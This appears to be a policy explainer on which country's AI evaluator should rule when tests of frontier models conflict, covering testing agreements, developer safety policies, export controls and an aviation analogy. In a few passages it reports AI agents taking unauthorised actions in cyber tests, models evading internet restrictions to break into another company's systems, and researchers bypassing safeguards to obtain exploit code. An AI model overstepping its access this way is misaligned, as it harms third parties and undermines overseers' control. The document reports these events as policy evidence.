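# Which Country's Evaluator Rules on Capability Thresholds for Multinational AI Developers

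## Who tests frontier AI models and what each tester can order

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most have their headquarters in one country and customers in many. Since 2023, governments have set up institutes to test these models for dangerous abilities, often before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In the European Union, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, is responsible for this testing and also enforces the EU AI Act.

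An evaluator is any organization outside the developer that tests a model, though here the word usually means a government institute. Several evaluators may test the same model and disagree about what it can do, and no treaty or law determines whose view prevails.

### Capability thresholds and outside evaluators

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. A model crosses one common threshold if it gives a person with ordinary scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Many laws and policies also use compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used in training. A developer knows that number before anyone tests the model. Only testing can show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the result depends partly on who tests and how.

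Specialists call the help that a model gives "uplift", meaning the difference between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it. One way to measure it is to set two groups the same task, give the model to one group and ordinary tools such as a search engine to the other, and compare how far each gets. Much remains open to argument, including who the participants should be, how long they should have, and which harmless task can stand in for the dangerous one. Official guidance is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a draft on 24 November 2026, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". The Commerce Department explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 put that term in place of "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. CAISI now officially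 bears the name CAISSI.)

Developers test their own models, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for governments to test them too. Developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality or consistency, and only governments hold the secret knowledge that some national security tests require. A company judging its own model also has a financial interest in the result. Developers benefit from government testing because it gives them free expert help. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. Accepting this help does not commit a developer to do what UK AISI says.

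### Access, measurement, judgement and consequence

Vetting a model has four steps, and bodies in different countries may be responsible for them. News reports often describe governments "vetting" or "clearing" a model as if this were a single act.

An evaluator's access to a model may be limited to sending it questions or may extend to inspecting its weights, the numbers that training produces. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats this difference as pivotal to how well a safety test works. Developers also frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Access that rests on goodwill can stop abruptly. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The administration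 reversed itself in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

An evaluator's findings, meaning what its tests show about a model, hold under particular conditions. Much depends on elicitation, the work of prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows its full ability. In cyber tests in July 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. Across 122 runs, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) cautions that this set-up limits how directly the results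 apply to ordinary customers. An evaluator that left the filters on would have learned more about the product and less about the underlying model. Neither approach is wrong, but the two could easily lead to findings that appear to conflict.

Judgement means comparing the finding with the threshold. If novices complete 40 per cent of a laboratory task with a model's help and 25 per cent without it, two institutes could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the model gave real help. At present the developer usually makes this judgement, since the leading companies write capability thresholds into their own safety policies and decide for themselves when a model has reached one.

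A ruling is a judgement that a threshold has or has not been crossed, together with the consequence attached to it. The consequence may be an extra safeguard, a delayed release, a withdrawal from sale or a halt to training. An institute can issue findings for years without making a ruling.

In June 2026 the four steps were publicly split among three bodies. UK AISI had tested two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their launch. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one member alleged that the institute had found ways round the models' guardrails, some of which could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed the testing, neither accepted nor disputed the rest, and said that the government had advised British companies on how to protect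 themselves. Anthropic had by then withdrawn the models in response to what Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as a rare Commerce Department directive. Britain therefore had access and a finding, Anthropic made the judgement on release, and an American department imposed the consequence. Another member of the Lords understood the American order to rest on security flaws in the model, but nobody in the debate traced it to the British tests.

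### What each institute can do

The table sets out who holds each step, and whether by law or by consent.

| Institute | Access | Measurement | Judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | By consent | Yes, including classified testing | Advice to developers and agencies | None of its own; other departments can act by law |
| UK AISI | By consent | Yes | Advice to developers and ministers | None |
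| AI Office (EU) | By law | Yes, or through experts the Commission appoints | By law | By law: safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines for refusal |
| Japan's institute | By consent | Yes, plus guidance on testing | Advice | None |
| Singapore's institute | By consent | Yes, mainly as research | Advice | None |
| South Korea's institute | By consent | Yes | Advice | None of its own; the science ministry can order corrections by law |

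CAISI has no power to give orders, but it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Under the same mandate, CAISI must guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which makes it poorly suited to settle any dispute between an American developer and a foreign evaluator.

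Fortune (2026) reported in August that the US administration's framework for vetting models before release was voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish it. An official told Quartz (2026) that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Yet OpenAI had just restricted GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners at the administration's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to a memo that Axios quoted. After the directive to Anthropic, few developers would treat a White House request as optional.

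Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a January 2026 exchange about what the British government could do if UK AISI judged that a model would seriously help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to sectoral laws, such as a procurement act that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, but named no power to delay or prohibit a release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported in July that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. The government has not ruled out legislation, but its approach was still voluntary when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, addressed the subject on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) shows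 him offering UK AISI's expertise to companies and other countries but announcing no new power.

Only the AI Office has the legal power to take all four steps. The European Commission's *Article 92*, its guide to that part of the AI Act, describes a power to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* dates the power from 2 August 2026, so it is four months old. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request safeguards where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", and may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This legal test is broader and vaguer than a capability threshold. A model could cross a developer's own threshold for biological weapons without meeting the test, or meet the test for some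 other reason.

The institutes of Japan, Singapore and South Korea are technical bodies. Japan's is in a government agency for information technology, Singapore's is at a university, and South Korea's is in a state research institute. Japan and South Korea both have a general AI statute, but only South Korea's, in force since January 2026, places binding safety duties on developers of very large models. South Korea's science ministry enforces the statute, so the institute's findings could contribute to a binding order, though the institute cannot issue one itself.

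Since 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has required a security assessment and a filing from companies that offer the public generative AI services able to influence public opinion. This amounts to legal control over release, but the rules deal mainly with the content a service produces, and much less with whether a model could help build a weapon. In 2025 a group of Chinese research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It has no known authority over releases.

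Foreign evaluators do test Chinese models. CAISI has assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, among others, and didn't need anyone's permission because both companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. But the tests come after release, when no government can recall the copies, so the results have almost no consequences.

### Home country and host market

A developer's home country is the one with legal authority over its headquarters, staff and model weights. A host market is a country or bloc where users can get a model built elsewhere. The home country of OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. The White House wanted its own review to come before UK AISI's "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Google DeepMind is harder to classify because it has a London headquarters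 and an American parent.

The distinction matters less for a release than one might expect, because sales divide by territory. If the EU bars a model, the developer can still sell it in Japan, and each host market can partly protect its own users without anyone else's agreement. A home-country order reaches further. The British minister told the Lords that Mythos and Fable were unavailable worldwide after the Commerce directive.

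Training, by contrast, happens in one country or a few, before there is a product for a host market to withdraw. A host country can threaten to shut out the finished model, but this works only if its market is large and the developer believes the threat. The measures in Article 93 likewise concern a model's safeguards and its place on the European market, and do not include an order to stop a training run. The home country can give such an order to people within its jurisdiction, and a third country that houses the data centre could also stop the run. The gap is serious because closing a market does not address dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or the developer's internal use of the model.

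### One model, three institutes

Suppose a developer has finished a model and wants to sell it worldwide. The developer has promised to hold the release and stop training the model's successor if the model crosses a set threshold, which is giving a person with ordinary scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Three institutes, one in the developer's home country and two in host markets, receive the same version of the model with its safeguards off, and each runs its own tests. The home institute and one of the others clear the model, but the third finds that it has crossed the threshold.

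A majority vote may be the wrong way to decide on release when two institutes' results support it and the third's do not. The third institute may have found a real capability that the others missed because its elicitation was better. It may also have run a noisy test or interpreted "real help" more strictly. Wrongly following it would keep a useful model from the public and stall the developer's work, while wrongly ignoring it would put a model on sale that helps people make weapons.

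There are five competing answers to the question of who should rule:

- The bodies that the developer has agreed to work with should rule, on whatever terms it accepted.
- The home country should rule for everyone, because it alone has authority over the company, its staff and the weights, and here it would let the model go on sale.
- Each market should rule for itself, so that the model would be on sale in two of the three places and barred from the third.
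- Countries should agree in advance to accept one another's test results, which would oblige the third to give weight to the two clearances, and perhaps the other two to give weight to its alarm.
- A joint or international evaluator should examine all the evidence and give one ruling that applies everywhere.

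## Testing agreements between developers and the US and UK institutes

The first answer is that the evaluator that counts is the one the developer has agreed to work with. Most government testing in the United States and Britain already relies on such agreements, and the case for this approach is mainly practical.

Agreements let testing start quickly. UK AISI was testing models within months of opening, while the AI Office's legal power to demand access began only in August 2026. The developer and the institute can also revise an agreement without waiting for a legislature. NIST describes CAISI's latest agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI.

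A developer's consent can also give evaluators access that few laws yet require, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues in detail. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which tells them little about risks inside the company. During internal testing, for example, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of the finished product comes too late to catch that. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get roughly the access an employee has, including to internal systems, documents and staff they can question. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, carried out the first one in March 2026. Anthropic has since given a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company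 is unlikely to give this much access to a body it distrusts, and a regulator that legally demands documents may get them without the explanations needed to understand them.

This is a good argument for letting developers and evaluators make agreements, but it does much less to settle conflicts between evaluators. Consent determines who gets to test, but it does not establish whose judgment takes priority when two institutes that have signed with the same developer disagree.

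### The agreements since 2024

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the memoranda as a framework for access to each company's major new models. The institute could test the models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted at the time that the memoranda were not legally binding.

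CAISI later renegotiated both agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* says the aim was to reflect Trump administration priorities, while NIST cites directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and some joint research. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, so a developer may learn a result without learning exactly how the testers reached it.

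NIST announced these agreements without publishing their terms, so outsiders do not know how long CAISI has to test a model, whether it needs the company's approval to publish, whether it may share results with UK AISI, or what happens if a company declines to submit a model. NIST also has not said which developers supply versions with reduced safeguards or which unreleased models CAISI has tested.

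It also has not explained what changed in the renegotiation. The body that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with in 2024 had "safety" in its name. By 2026 the government had renamed it and given it a duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. A government can change its evaluator's instructions after a developer has agreed to work with that evaluator.

Britain's arrangements go back to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where leading developers agreed in principle to government testing. In 2025, the British government signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are public, but they deal mostly with public services and economic growth and contain little detail about testing.

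METR has been more open about its terms. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot check much of the reasoning behind it. If a second evaluator had reached the opposite conclusion on similar terms, nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the evidence. Other countries' institutes could not have done so either, unless their own agreements gave them the same access.

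### The joint tests of late 2024

The American and British governments signed a memorandum in April 2024 to work together on testing. That autumn, their institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They published a joint report on Sonnet in November and one on o1 in December.

Both reports covered biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development. The Claude report also covered how well the model's safeguards worked. Each institute used its own tasks and staff, and compared the new model with earlier ones. The institutes gave their findings to the developer before the model's release and then published them together, with each institute's results under its own name.

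Although the institutes issued a single report, they drew no overall conclusion, so they never had to decide what to do if their results conflicted. They described their results as preliminary and did not say whether either model was fit for release. The exercise is a useful precedent for sharing evidence but almost useless as one for settling disputes, because the procedure had no way for one institute's view to prevail over the other's.

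It also depended on four relationships, one between each institute and each developer. If either company had refused either institute, the two institutes would not have produced a joint report on its model.

Private evaluators now work on the same basis, with the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past evaluations. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, both in partnership with the developer. It tested the openly published Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Evaluators need consent only for closed models, but those include most of the strongest ones.

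### Why access can work like jurisdiction

When it was founded, UK AISI said that it was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for release decisions by the companies whose models it tested. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. On paper, then, an agreement with UK AISI gives Britain information but no authority.

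In practice, the timing of that information gives it some authority. A developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold using the evidence it has at that moment. An institute with early access can add its findings while the developer can still retrain the model, strengthen a filter or postpone the launch. Without early access, an institute has to test the public version with the filters on, when users already have the model and the developer can only patch or withdraw it.

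Suppose the developer in the example of the three institutes had agreements only with the two that cleared its model. The third institute would not have raised an alarm by the day of release, so there would be no conflict to resolve. The developer's choice of testers would have decided the outcome, even if it had acted in good faith and signed with the two institutes it knew best or the two with the most staff.

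An institute that tests by consent has access only as long as the developer allows it, whereas a court with jurisdiction can insist on hearing a case. Access is therefore a weak kind of jurisdiction, and it is weaker for some institutes than for others. After the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, an American company that refused CAISI would have to consider the department's reaction. UK AISI has no comparable backing, as the White House's request in September showed, so a developer would find an agreement with it much easier to leave.

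### Outside findings in the developers' own policies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose July version was still current in early December, company staff assess the risks of Anthropic's models and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on what to develop or release. An outside organization conducting a full review sees the report with few or no redactions, and Anthropic asks it to publish comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with the report's main claims. The company wants those comments to carry "significant weight" with the public and its own employees, but it does not commit to following them.

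Anthropic guarantees an outside review in only two situations. The first is when the company has concluded that a model is past its threshold for automated AI research and has heavily redacted its report on that model. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board and approves the choice of reviewers, requests a review. Unless the Trust requests one, no review is guaranteed when the company wrongly concludes that a model falls short of the threshold, which is when an outside check would help most.

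In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy had no provision for making METR's opinion binding.

In a 10 November filing for its stock-market listing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had concluded it met the threshold for automated research. It based this conclusion on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".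 Zinner observes that both judgements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Two national institutes could appear to disagree in the same way if one assessed the model and the other assessed the developer.

Anthropic both writes the threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at double the expected rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The company revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision addressed a disputed case, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them but the overall pace is level or slowing. Anthropic does not count that as a crossing, and it acknowledges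 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even if an outside evaluator measures the effect of the tools accurately, whether the threshold has been crossed still depends on how the developer defines it.

The consequences are also milder than in the example of the three institutes. Anthropic has a threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For such models it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as filters, access controls and security measures, but not to hold back the release. It firmly commits to delay only for models past the automated-research threshold, and only if it has a clear lead over its competitors or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It may pause in other circumstances but has not committed to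 doing so. Even if Anthropic accepted an institute's finding on biological weapons as final, its policy would not require it to stop training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is stricter. It requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level in an area such as biological weapons, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The advisory group may seek independent opinions, but it considers them as part of the evidence. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it meets Californian and European rules, and confirmed that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. A day later, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*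 (2026) described the purpose of outside evaluations as providing "additional evidence" about capabilities and safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise leaves the decision to the company's own governance bodies. The company may bring in outside evaluators. It also aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company chooses which governments to tell, and they have no say in the ruling.

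The three policies therefore all leave the decision to the developer. Under guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of leading developers, outside assessors can help confirm that a company's tests measure the right things, but the developer also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

None of the three policies has a rule for conflicting outside findings. Anthropic's lets the company divide a Risk Report among several reviewers, provided that at least one covers each part. This makes sense when the reviewers have different expertise, but it also makes it less likely that two will answer the same question and disagree. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, instead asks companies to bring in several evaluation organizations and let them share how their conclusions differ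 from one another and from those of company employees. Under that proposal, the public would at least learn of a conflict, though the developer would still resolve it.

### How often developers act on what evaluators find

A non-binding finding may still change what a company does. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of such changes. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety policies.

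They then set criteria for significant risk, which 179 findings met. For 154 of those, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly credited it to the finding. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding government action in only one case.

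The 86 per cent is best read as an upper limit on how often companies ignored a significant finding, because a developer that quietly repairs a flaw before launch leaves no public record. Testing under an agreement should lead to such repairs when it goes well. UK AISI is said to have found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, which could have led to many of them. The figure also combines government institutes with academics and private groups, so it does not show whether companies respond better to evaluators they have agreements with.

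Even so, the study weakens the case for consent. That case depends on developers taking their chosen evaluators seriously, and for most significant findings the public cannot tell whether developers did so. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those already used in these sectors. A testing agreement could include these mechanisms without a new law.

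A developer could go further and promise in advance to treat a named institute's finding as final, as companies do when they sign an arbitration clause, and could name a second body to decide if two institutes disagree. This would be the strongest version of the view that consent decides which evaluator rules, because it would settle whose finding prevails. But arbitration works because the people affected by the result have usually signed the contract, and because courts will enforce the award. People who might die from a weapon built with a model's help have not agreed to the arrangement. And a developer that could leave the agreement on short notice would be most tempted to do so when a finding was about to block a release.

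Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate, so the company does not defend voluntary review as a permanent answer. The policy also recommends that countries harmonize their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and described Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards it. Someone would then have to choose the third parties, and the US government is best placed to impose a choice on OpenAI and Anthropic.

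## The case for the developer's home country

A developer can leave a testing agreement, but it can't easily leave the country where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. The second answer is that the home country's ruling should hold everywhere, because only that country can make the developer obey at every stage. The United States partly acted on this view in 2026, mostly without a published rule. Aviation regulators have used a more careful version of this approach for decades.

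### What the home country controls

A government with authority over the company's executives, engineers and security staff can stop them from selling a model, copying its weights or running it at all. This power extends to training and internal use, over which the governments of host markets have little control. However, a developer that rents data centres abroad puts some of its computing power under another government's authority.

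The home country may also know more about the threat. An evaluator who knows which flaws in military networks or power grids remain unfixed can better judge what damage a model that is good at hacking would do. The government can also repair those flaws before others get the model, and the America First Policy Institute defends early American access on this ground. Governments share knowledge of such flaws with few allies and rarely in full, so an international panel would probably have less evidence. Britain has capable intelligence agencies of its own, so the home country's advantage over it is smaller than over most other countries.

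Finally, a single ruling is quick and clear. The developer gets one answer and cannot play institutes off against one another. Everyone also knows which government to blame if the answer is wrong, though only its own citizens can vote it out. Banking supervisors use similar reasoning when they give a bank's home country the lead. The drawback, in the example of the three institutes, is that the third institute's alarm would have no effect in any market.

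### The American interventions of June and July 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones qualify. Developers could give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That period ends when the first outside partner gets the model, possibly well before the public launch, so the government would have access before any other early user. The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

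On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the requirement covered its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

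Anthropic gives the fullest public account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It says the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the report revealed a gap in Fable's safeguards rather than a new dangerous ability, so no capability threshold was involved.

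The government has also explained its decision publicly, though in less detail. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was the part of the department that assesses models. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

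An unnamed person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic has publicly confirmed the testing, but nobody has confirmed the approval on the record. If the source is right, the home country approved the model and reversed that decision within days.

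On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

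For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the government requested a limited release rather than ordering one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, says the company had already judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" cyber threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The home government therefore obtained a restriction even though the developer had judged that the model did not meet the threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that uncertainty about its tests was one reason for a phased release.

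How the restriction ended is disputed. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission after tests by CAISI, during which OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The general release came on 9 July. Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government now chose which organizations got early access to the most capable models. The White House again called the arrangement voluntary.

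Kessler's testimony is better evidence on that point than any of the anonymous accounts. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that hears this from the head of export controls has a strong reason to volunteer.

### British access in September and October

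When the administration finished its unpublished framework in early August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 13 October 2026, also described a de facto licensing system. He found several questions unresolved, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

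Britain had by then run into that second problem. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access. Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organizations could use the model while it coordinated wider access with the US government, but it did not explain why it left out UK AISI. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so not all American developers had shut it out.

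Politico made the White House request public on 24 September. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) noted that Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Stan adds that the request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. All three sources were anonymous. The administration official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, which might explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but nobody has documented a connection.

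The official's stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. If the British institute has to wait for the American review, and a developer releases a model as soon as that review ends, the institute cannot test the model before release.

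There is even less public evidence for the reversal. The Telegraph reported it on 11 October, and Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times. The report did not suggest that the administration had given up the power to make the same request again.

### How far American law reaches

The June letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

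Much of the dispute is about whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over such access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's likely reply that access might amount to handing over the technology, because foreign users could question a model at huge scale and train a copy on its answers (distillation). The essay finds this argument weak because export rules let foreigners in the United States receive the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

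Access to the weights themselves, by contrast, is probably a transfer of technology, according to the essay. That would give Commerce a stronger legal basis for restricting where the weights go or which foreign employees handle them. This helps the case for home-country rule, because the law would be strongest where host markets have the least control.

Export law does not help much with training, because it governs transfers to foreigners. The June letter did not forbid Anthropic's American employees to use the models or train a successor. Just Security argues that a mandatory licensing system would need a statute, and the executive order did not invoke one. The power to halt a training run is the home country's main advantage over host markets, but none of the American actions of 2026 used that power, and using it would probably require a new law.

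### The state of design in aviation

Aviation gives the home country a similar lead, and duties to go with it. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944 and its technical annexes, the state of design is the country with jurisdiction over the organization responsible for an aircraft's design. Its aviation authority examines the design and issues a type certificate. Authorities in other countries then validate that certificate. They usually focus on new features and on points where their own rules differ, accept much of the remaining work, and issue their own certificate.

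It makes practical sense for an aircraft's state of design to lead, because it can inspect the manufacturer's records, question its engineers and require a change to every aircraft of the type. Repeating the whole examination in each country would take years and occupy scarce specialists. The same reasons support having the American institute lead on an American model, provided that it has the staff and shares what it learns.

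Aviation rules require that sharing. The state of design must send essential safety information to the countries where the aircraft are registered, and those countries must report faults back. The certification requirements are public, and each country keeps control of its own airspace. The American AI framework, by contrast, is unpublished, and in September the White House asked developers to withhold models from the foreign institute best placed to check American findings.

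The aviation bargain is also reciprocal. The United States certifies Boeing's aircraft and the European Union certifies Airbus's, so each has a reason to treat the other's work fairly. Most of the strongest closed AI models come from American companies, so the United States has little need for British rulings on British models, though Britain can offer expertise and a market.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

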